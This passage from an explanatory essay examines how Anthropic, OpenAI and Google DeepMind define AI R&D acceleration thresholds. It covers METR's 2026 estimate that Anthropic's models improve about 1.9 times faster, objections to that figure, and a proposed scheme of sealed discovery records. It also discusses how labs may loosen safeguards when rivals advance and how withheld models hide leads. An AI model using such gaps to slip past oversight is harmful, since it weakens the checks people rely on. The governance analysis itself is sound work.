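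The leading closed labs are much closer to one another. At the end of February 2026, the best publicly scored models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were within 1.4 points of each other in Epoch's data, which is about one month of progress at 15 points a year. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led its two rivals' public models by about 3 points, or two to three months. These gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in each score. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published in The Decoder, reports that first place on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

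A short delay between models doesn't prove that techniques spread quickly. Two labs can reach the same score with different techniques, or one can make up for a missing technique with more chips. Release dates may also come long after the work behind them, as with o1.

### Secrecy and unreleased models

Secrecy lengthens the delay partly by keeping rivals from learning what works, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report. If a lab also withholds its model, rivals can't train on the model's answers.

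If a leader uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, and its followers match each release four months later, the true delay is seven months. That is a gap of almost 9 points if progress runs at 15 points a year, or 17.5 points if it runs at 30.

Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap because companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or competitive reasons. Outsiders can't easily correct for this. In spring 2026, Redwood Research made a related complaint about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, and it seemed much better than any public model, so outsiders could not easily judge how much it was speeding up Anthropic's research.

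Holding models back can even hide the growth of a lead completely. In the example with no spread, the leader reaches 180 after a year at double pace, while its rival reaches 160. If the leader has meanwhile started keeping its models private for six months, its best public model is the one from month 6, which scores 165. Someone comparing released models will see a gap of 5 points, the same as at the start, although the true gap is 20.

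## Whose progress the developers' thresholds refer to

If AI doubles one laboratory's pace, the field may speed up by much less. A developer that promises to act when AI dramatically speeds up progress should therefore specify whose progress it means, what baseline it uses, and whether a discovery counts if a rival was about to make it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have AI R&D thresholds, but none has fully answered these questions.

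### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic added an AI R&D threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Because AI R&D-4 concerned one job at one company, a rival's discoveries did not affect whether a model met it.

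In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced both with a single threshold, which a model would reach if it could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had previously used the same test to explain AI R&D-5. The company was founded in 2021, so the baseline must have included other companies' progress. But the phrase left open whether the faster progress had to be Anthropic's own or the whole field's.

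Version 3.1 was the rewording of April 2026 in which Anthropic ruled out researchers' productivity as the measure. The company rewrote the threshold again in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A model can now meet it in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
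- The pace of AI progress has dramatically increased, probably for reasons related to the automation of AI research.

For an increase in pace to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. The word "expect" allows the company to declare the threshold met before it has built the faster-improving models, and "plausible" means it doesn't have to prove that AI was responsible.

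A footnote explains what doubling the rate of progress means. If, in a normal year, developers triple the computing power they use and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, effective compute grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two (9 × 9). At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold, because each year's growth multiplies the last.

This is a demanding test if only the algorithms speed up. With computing power still growing 3-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to reach 81-fold overall (3 × 27). That is three years' worth of improvement, which matches the threefold speed-up Cotra calculated for the case where techniques supply half of the growth. The footnote adds that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

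### Why a steady pace does not count

In version 3.4, Anthropic also answered a question that had come up in discussions of the policy. It does not consider the threshold met if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if it estimates that progress would have been far slower without AI.

The new wording rules this out by using two baselines. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has observed without them. In other words:

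required pace = 2 × the larger of (expected pace without AI, fastest sustained pace seen without AI)

The table shows three made-up cases, with progress measured in ECI points per year. In each, the fastest sustained pace without AI was 15, so progress must reach at least 30.

| Expected pace without AI | Actual pace with AI | Twice the expected pace? | Twice the fastest past pace? | Fast enough? |
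|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | Yes | No | No |
| 15 | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 30 | No | Yes | No |

In the first case, ideas have become so hard to find that progress would have slowed to 6 points a year without AI. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as that, but this has only kept it at its old rate. In the last case, a surge in chip supply would have raised the pace to 20 points a year even without AI, so AI has raised it by only half.

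Anthropic excludes the first case because the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If other factors have been slowing progress as much as AI has been speeding it up, they may continue to, and the pace may stay steady. The company also admits that it has found the threshold hard to define.

Because of this change, a counterfactual estimate alone cannot show that the threshold has been met. Even if Anthropic's researchers showed that every technique they found last year would have taken twice as long without AI, progress would also have to be twice as fast as it had ever been for a sustained period.

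Anthropic counts past progress as sustained only if it lasted at least three generations of models. This keeps a one-off jump, of the kind Ord warned about, from setting the baseline too high. Anthropic sets no similar minimum for the new, faster pace, although the footnote defines doubling in terms of a whole year's progress.

### Anthropic's pace or everyone's

Version 3.4 still refers to "the pace of AI progress" without specifying whose. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic means the whole field. It uses "our" when it describes its models replacing its research staff, but not when it describes the pace of progress. It also says that faster AI research could make all the other dangers in the policy develop very quickly, which depends on what every developer can build. The threshold appears in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, so Anthropic probably didn't write it with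 only its own models in mind.

Other parts of the policy fit better if the threshold refers to Anthropic's own pace. The company calls a model "highly capable" if the model crosses this threshold, and it has special commitments for when it has such a model and no competitor will soon have one. These commitments would make little sense if the threshold referred to the whole field, because a rival's AI could then push Anthropic over it by speeding up the rival's research, even if Anthropic's own models had not improved any faster. When the company announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it also relied partly on the models it expected to build itself.

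The threshold therefore seems more likely to refer to the company's own pace, but the baseline could come from the whole field. Anthropic refers to the fastest progress "we've observed", which could include other companies' progress. The difference matters for a developer that is catching up. Suppose its own fastest sustained pace was 10 points a year, while the leaders managed 15. If it now gains 20 points a year, it has doubled its own record but is only a third faster than the leaders were. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz thinks there is some chance that the change in Anthropic's own trend partly reflects catching up with OpenAI.

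### What a rival's discovery would change

If lab A applied Anthropic's threshold to itself, it would compare how quickly its models improved over the year with progress in the absence of significant AI contributions to research. The threshold does not depend on when a particular technique would have arrived without AI, or on whether a rival found it too, so it would not matter if lab B found the same technique two months after A.

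That baseline seems to remove AI from all research, not just one company's. In the earlier example, in which labs A and B publish everything, A's AI alone speeds up the field by 20%, while AI at both labs speeds it up by 60%. Under this reading, the relevant figure is 60%, and B's AI-assisted discoveries can't be used to argue that A would have progressed nearly as fast without AI.

Someone could instead read "AI contributions to AI R&D" as contributions to Anthropic's own research. Anthropic is more explicit about the counterfactual in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which concerns whether a model lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so the team's access to another company's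 2026 model makes no difference. The AI R&D threshold has no such footnote.

Rivals can still affect the result indirectly, because Anthropic's models improve faster if it copies techniques that other companies found with the help of their own AI. Anthropic requires the doubling to be plausibly due to the automation of research but does not specify whose. A company could therefore meet the threshold partly because its rivals had automated their work. If it counted only the effects of its own AI, it would have to estimate how much of its progress came from elsewhere.

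### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI's threshold is for productivity within the company. How much help its researchers get doesn't depend on whether a rival is about to find the same techniques. Because the baseline is fixed at 2024, help that researchers have since come to take for granted still counts.

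The higher level, Critical, is for fully automated AI research. One sign would be an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. The other would be an AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 as an example of one generation. Five times the pace is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. With the numbers in Anthropic's footnote, a year at five times the pace would increase effective compute about 59,000-fold (9⁵), compared with 81-fold (9²) at double the pace.

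OpenAI doesn't specify whose progress in 2024 is the baseline, although both models in its example are its own. The new AI must cause the faster progress, so improvements OpenAI copied from a rival presumably wouldn't count.

These definitions may not last. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in it. OpenAI was still using the levels High and Critical in November.

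The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost.

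As in Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's level for automation refers to the company's own staff, but its level for acceleration refers to AI progress in general. An earlier version compared progress with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The later wording gives no dates and doesn't define "substantially", so Google DeepMind has more room for judgement than Anthropic does.

| Threshold | Whose work or progress | Baseline |
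|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacing staff | Anthropic's | Its research staff and their cost |
| Anthropic, faster progress | Not specified, probably Anthropic's | Expected pace and fastest sustained pace, both without significant AI help |
| OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (faster progress) | Not specified, probably OpenAI's | Time that equivalent progress took in 2024 |
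| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Not specified | Historical rates of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Google's research teams | Those teams and their cost |

Under all six, a developer can reach the threshold even if a rival makes the same discoveries at the same time. A company could instead write a threshold that depends on whether alternatives exist. Meta's framework of February 2025, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not AI research, put a model at the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta could presumably argue that its model did not qualify if attackers could do the same thing with another company's model.

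### OpenAI's High rating in November 2026

On 17 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new models. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, does not. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached that threshold. OpenAI calls Astra the first model at this level that it has released outside the company, so an unreleased model may have reached the threshold earlier.

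Mowshowitz lists the five tests OpenAI used, which required the model to work out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write small programs that run faster on an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve a model that was already trained, and build models for machine-learning competitions. According to the blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, Astra cut the small model's training time by an average of about 43%, and Sol by about 15%.

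The tests measure how well a model performs assigned research tasks, while the High threshold concerns how much it helps OpenAI's researchers in practice. Someone has to judge how the test results relate to that help. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally, but don't give a great picture by themselves.

None of the tests measures whether OpenAI's models are improving faster than before. OpenAI has its own version of the ECI, but Mowshowitz found too few data points to tell whether Astra was on the existing trend or above it. This doesn't count against the rating, because OpenAI's High level requires only a sufficiently helpful model, not faster progress. Anthropic's threshold can require evidence of faster progress, so the two companies' announcements that November are hard to compare.

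### Where rivals affect the response

Rivals matter much more once a developer has reached a threshold and has to decide what to do. Anthropic has taken rivals into account since its first policy, in 2023. Williams and Freund explain that this version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

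Version 3.0 made competition central to Anthropic's policy. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

Some consequences of crossing the AI R&D threshold still don't depend on rivals. For instance, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and redacts its published risk report so heavily that outsiders can't judge the conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full report. But Anthropic only recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even the best-resourced attackers could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own.

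Anthropic can also use what it calls marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead, arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risk that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. This resembles the argument that someone else would have found the technique anyway, but it concerns what Anthropic should do, not whether AI has sped up progress.

The policy puts conditions on this argument. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify its decision, it must report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also explain how much this comparison affected its judgement, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need the board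 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to approve the report too.

Anthropic must still assess the absolute risk of its models, which is the risk that remains after its own safeguards. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from everyone else. Anthropic can therefore cite a rival's equally dangerous model to help justify a release, but not to show that its own model is safe.

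An appendix to the policy describes when Anthropic would delay development or deployment because of its position relative to competitors. The table shows how the appendix would apply to a highly capable model. The last two rows follow because neither commitment to delay would apply.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Its commitment to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
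| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| At least one is close and lacks such an argument | None |
| Too little evidence to tell | None |

Suppose lab A adopts these rules and develops a highly capable model in month 10, while lab B, which has weak safeguards, will have one in month 12. B's progress does not change whether A has crossed the threshold. But A probably has no commitment to delay, because B will soon have a similar model. Even if two months counted as a significant lead, the commitment would end once A lost that lead, whether or not A had finished its safety work.

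Secrecy weakens the commitment further. The commitment applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and such evidence is hard to get when a company keeps its best models private. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. It writes that it would strongly consider delaying in the other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must then judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Without such an adjustment, OpenAI must strengthen security when a model reaches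 High for self-improvement. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI makes no specific commitment to delay if it is ahead. A competitor can give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards, but having no such competitor does not add to its obligations.

Google DeepMind's clause is more general. The company notes that some safeguards do much less good if only one developer uses them, and that whether it follows its own framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules. It doesn't specify how many others, or how similar the rules would have to be.

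## What has been measured at one lab and across the field

To apply any of these thresholds, a developer needs estimates of how fast its models are improving and how much of that speed is due to AI. METR tried to estimate both in its assessment of Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, they wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. They also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips or data, that might prevent further acceleration.

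Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data Anthropic shared. It covers benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, improvements in algorithms, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for this kind of work, although AI companies give it model access and usage credits.

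METR mainly asked about Anthropic's own progress, and the data in its summary come from inside the company, so they can't show when OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have found the same techniques. METR also compared Anthropic's benchmark scores with those of other developers' models, but similar scores don't show that the developers used the same techniques.

### The steeper line

METR's main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, the company made about as much progress on benchmarks as it had between October 2023 and October 2025. The recent line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, according to the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), so the earlier line must have risen by about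 15.

The data include three unreleased models that are better than any public model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. They raise the estimate somewhat, since Anthropic left out the newest of them when it calculated a speed-up of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 system card.

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Almost every version gave a speed-up of about two, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the written version of her podcast episode. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it also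 accounts for the possibility that the index may not measure ability well.

The index favours tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The index could also understate the speed-up. Rodriguez reports that METR points out that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been rising much faster, even though AI has recently helped to solve famous open problems.

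The steeper line shows Anthropic's pace but doesn't establish a counterfactual. The line would look the same if the company had sped up only because its competitors started publishing more.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this estimate partly by ruling out other explanations. Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but steady growth in compute already contributed to the earlier, slower trend, so compute could have caused the acceleration only by growing faster than before. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in it was not the cause.

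Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they can explain why it has lasted. There is also direct evidence that AI helped. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions only because they could try ten ideas on Claude and see which worked. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the timing as evidence that AI contributed.

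We can use the 80% figure to estimate Anthropic's pace without AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then:

pace without AI = 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the earlier pace

AI's effect on today's pace = 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

On METR's central figures, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be now. Anthropic's threshold is twice the pace expected without significant AI help. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it, but these figures put the October pace somewhat below it. But Anthropic's staff were already using AI to some extent before October 2025, so AI's full effect may be larger than 1.6. The uncertainty in both inputs could also easily change the result.

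This lab-level estimate doesn't specify whether rivals would also lack AI. If they did, they would publish fewer techniques for Anthropic to copy, and Anthropic's pace without AI would be even lower.

Staff report much larger effects. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the whole company's.

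However, a twelvefold gain in productivity is compatible with a doubling of pace. Under Cotra's assumptions, researchers who are 12 times as productive find techniques about 3.5 times as fast (the square root of 12). If techniques supply half of the growth in capability, the overall pace rises about 2.2-fold (½ + ½ × 3.5). So the staff could be roughly right, but this calculation doesn't show that they are.

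Code output has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research Claude does from start to finish under human supervision. Rodriguez reports that this share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. The share is hard to convert into a speed-up, because if people could have done the same work just as quickly, the company's pace would be unchanged.

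### What Anthropic had reported before

Anthropic first reported a possible bend in its own trend line in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The size of the bend depended on where the company split the data. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the two extremes. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with one split, a ratio of 1.86, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with another, a ratio of about 4.3. Mythos Preview was far above the old line, so the new line was steeper when Anthropic fitted it to fewer earlier models.

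Anthropic interviewed its researchers about the gains behind the model and traced them to human research, so at that point it was reporting faster progress without crediting it to AI. Mythos Preview had been almost six points above the old trend, but Anthropic's next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above it. The apparent speedup could therefore have come from a single unusual model. The later unreleased models made that explanation less likely. METR's slope of about 29 points a year is also very close to the lower of Anthropic's two April estimates.

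Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess the dangers of its models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

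According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic accepted in the August report that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

Rodriguez quotes Anthropic as having reported in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, and the difference from 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The two claims from August also use different comparisons. If AI also caused 80% of the acceleration then, a pace of 1.97 times the old one would be only about 1.65 times what Anthropic would have managed without AI. Anthropic could therefore have been right about AI's effect even though its progress had almost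 doubled.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose over the autumn. Mowshowitz notes that the company put it at 1.5 or more in the system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7. On the day METR published its figure of 1.9, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company said it was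 evaluating the implications but did not explain what it would do as a result.

That judgement is partly a forecast because it relies on future models. Like METR's slope, it concerns pace and doesn't require knowing what rivals had found.

### Was it a jump?

Ord's objection about one-off jumps applies to METR's line because Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. When he allows for a jump at Mythos, the later line is only about 1.4 times as steep as the earlier one.

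Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and that the benchmark scores were only the part left unredacted. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is a reasonable answer to Ord, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

The LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart with the help of Claude Opus 5.5 and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. The ratio rises to 1.69 if the steeper slope begins ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, which allows time for the model's help to affect later models. On this view, METR is right that a jump alone can't explain the scores, but the acceleration may have been closer to 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

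| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR, change of slope in October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and steeper slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and steeper slope at once | 1.63 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |

All of these compare Anthropic with its own past and show some acceleration. The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters a lot to a company whose threshold is a doubling.

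A related objection is that Anthropic might have used more training compute than its usual trend would predict. Forecasting AI Futures suggested this after the Mythos Preview release, though it could not find reliable estimates. If so, progress should have slowed again once compute returned to trend, but the unreleased models of summer and autumn 2026 suggest that it did not.

METR rules out compute as the cause, even though Mythos used much more computing power. One possible explanation, which dprkay proposes, is that Mythos was on the long-run trend and the smaller Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it. Computing power could then have grown at its normal rate over the whole period, despite rising sharply from one model to the next.

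METR's conclusion about compute also concerns training, but running thousands of AI assistants takes computing power too. From an OpenAI chart, dprkay estimates that the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers were using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. METR attributes the resulting gains to AI in its 80% figure, but a lab without AI could have spent some of that money in other ways, so it would lose less than the figure suggests.

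Hiring may also have mattered. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned it, one of whom called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation. As with training compute, steady hiring would already be part of the earlier slope, so the number or quality of researchers would need to have grown unusually fast to change it.

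### Or was Anthropic catching up?

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of with earlier Anthropic models. Lorica puts the reduced figure at 1.4. Rodriguez gives no number for this comparison and uses 1.4 only for Ord's calculation, which concerns Anthropic's models alone. The two results may happen to be the same, but the direction of the change is safer to rely on than its exact size.

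The size of the speed-up depends on the baseline. If Anthropic now gains 29 points a year, it has sped up by a factor of 1.9 against an earlier pace of 15, but only 1.4 against a pace of 21. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with developers that had already sped up, or that its earlier models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were.

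*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, gives a detailed version of the first explanation. The best score on the public Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. According to nostalgebraist, this reflected an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then set the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace increased by a similar factor. This change is visible even without the unreleased models.

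OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, about a year apart, so the frontier did not double its pace twice. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding assistants, which were not good enough in 2024, and nostalgebraist asks why we should explain Anthropic's differently. Both companies may instead have sped up because they began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

METR accepts part of this. Infobae reports that METR lists unusually slow growth at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high. METR's case for crediting AI depends more on the speed-up having lasted. But if nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's faster pace also lasted long after it began in 2024, so a new training method can apparently raise a company's pace for a long time without much help from AI. This is a stronger objection to the 80% figure than to the doubling.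 To answer it, METR would need to show how much of Anthropic's recent progress came from reinforcement learning and how much AI contributed to that, which is the kind of detail Anthropic does not want to publish.

METR's result has had at least one independent check. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to compare Anthropic with other developers. He expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. His check supports the claim that Anthropic sped up, but benchmark scores can't show why.

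Anthropic may have sped up by using a technique that its rivals already had. If this kind of catching up explains most of the acceleration, Anthropic's doubling did much less for the field than for Anthropic.

### The trend across the field

Epoch's public index is the most direct measure of the field's pace. As of September 2026, the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If every leading developer had doubled its pace in late 2025, as Anthropic did, the best score should have started rising noticeably faster. We can't compare the 14 points directly with Anthropic's 29, because the two indexes use different benchmarks.

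The public trend could also miss a recent acceleration because it leaves out unreleased models. METR needed Anthropic's unreleased models to reach its figure of 1.9.

Another problem is that the field's best score can start rising faster even if no company changes its pace. Suppose one lab scores 150 and gains 15 points a year, while another scores 140 and gains 25. After a year, both score 165. From then on, the second lab leads, and the best score in the field rises by 25 points a year instead of 15.

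The same thing can happen with revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. If Anthropic kept growing that fast once it earned most of the revenue, that would be a real acceleration for the field, but Todd leaves open whether it can.

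To test for acceleration across the field, Epoch AI compares several possible trends. The simplest is a straight line, y = a + bt, in which capability y rises by b in each unit of time t. Another is a curve, y = a + bt + ct², which gets steadily steeper if c is above zero. Epoch also fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows for both a jump in capability and a change of slope with reasoning. This last option is especially useful here because it separates the effect of one new technique from a general increase in pace. A similar test for each company would help settle whether Anthropic's acceleration was a late version of OpenAI's.

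Tests of public models' capabilities give a different kind of field-level evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Any lab can rent these models, so the tests indicate how much help is available to everyone, but they do not show how much faster anyone makes discoveries with it.

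We could measure the field's pace perfectly and still not know how fast it would move without AI, because AI can contribute a lot even when the pace is steady. To estimate this counterfactual, we would need to know what several companies discovered, when they discovered it, and how much AI contributed to each discovery.

### Records that could show how close rivals were

Companies could collect this information by keeping sealed, dated records of their discoveries. The scheme below is a suggestion.

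Whenever a lab found a technique that clearly improved its models, its staff would write down what the technique did, when they first tried it, when it worked at full scale and what AI had contributed. Before they could know when a rival would find the technique, they would also estimate when they would have found it without AI. The lab could then publish a cryptographic hash of the record, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing useful about the technique, but anyone who later sees the record can confirm that it hasn't changed since the hash was published.

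When a rival published the same technique, an outside reviewer could open the record and compare the dates. Many discoveries are never published, so it would be better if several companies gave their records to the same reviewer. The reviewer would match techniques by what they achieve rather than how they work.

Suppose a lab estimates that AI gave it each of four techniques six months early. The records show that a rival found the first technique one month after the lab, the second after four months, the third after nine, and the fourth not at all during the year that the records cover. If only this lab had given up AI, and the rival's work had not depended on it, the field would have lost:

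(1 + 4 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 4.25 months per technique

The lab estimated its own gain at six months, so in this example about 70% of that gain also brought forward the first discovery anywhere. If the rival had published only the second technique, someone relying on papers would have calculated a field-level gain of 5.5 months, because they wouldn't have known how close the rival was to the first technique.

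The records would also need to show whether the rival had used AI. If it needed AI to find the first two techniques so soon, taking AI away from every lab could delay the field by up to six months for each technique. The reviewer would also have to check whether the rival started work before it could have heard about the first lab's success.

The weakest part of the scheme is the estimate of how long the lab would have taken without AI. A lab could improve this estimate by choosing some smaller projects at random and having researchers do them without AI. That would slow down a company in a race, and the results might not apply to rare, important discoveries. But the lab could at least check its estimates against how long those projects took.

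Anthropic already has some of the records needed. METR saw internal documents on Claude's independent contributions to research and data crediting progress to particular staff. Anthropic has also committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could keep such records. Getting its competitors to do the same would be harder, because an outside reviewer would then hold the most valuable secrets of several rival companies.

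## Whether a threshold should follow one developer or the whole field

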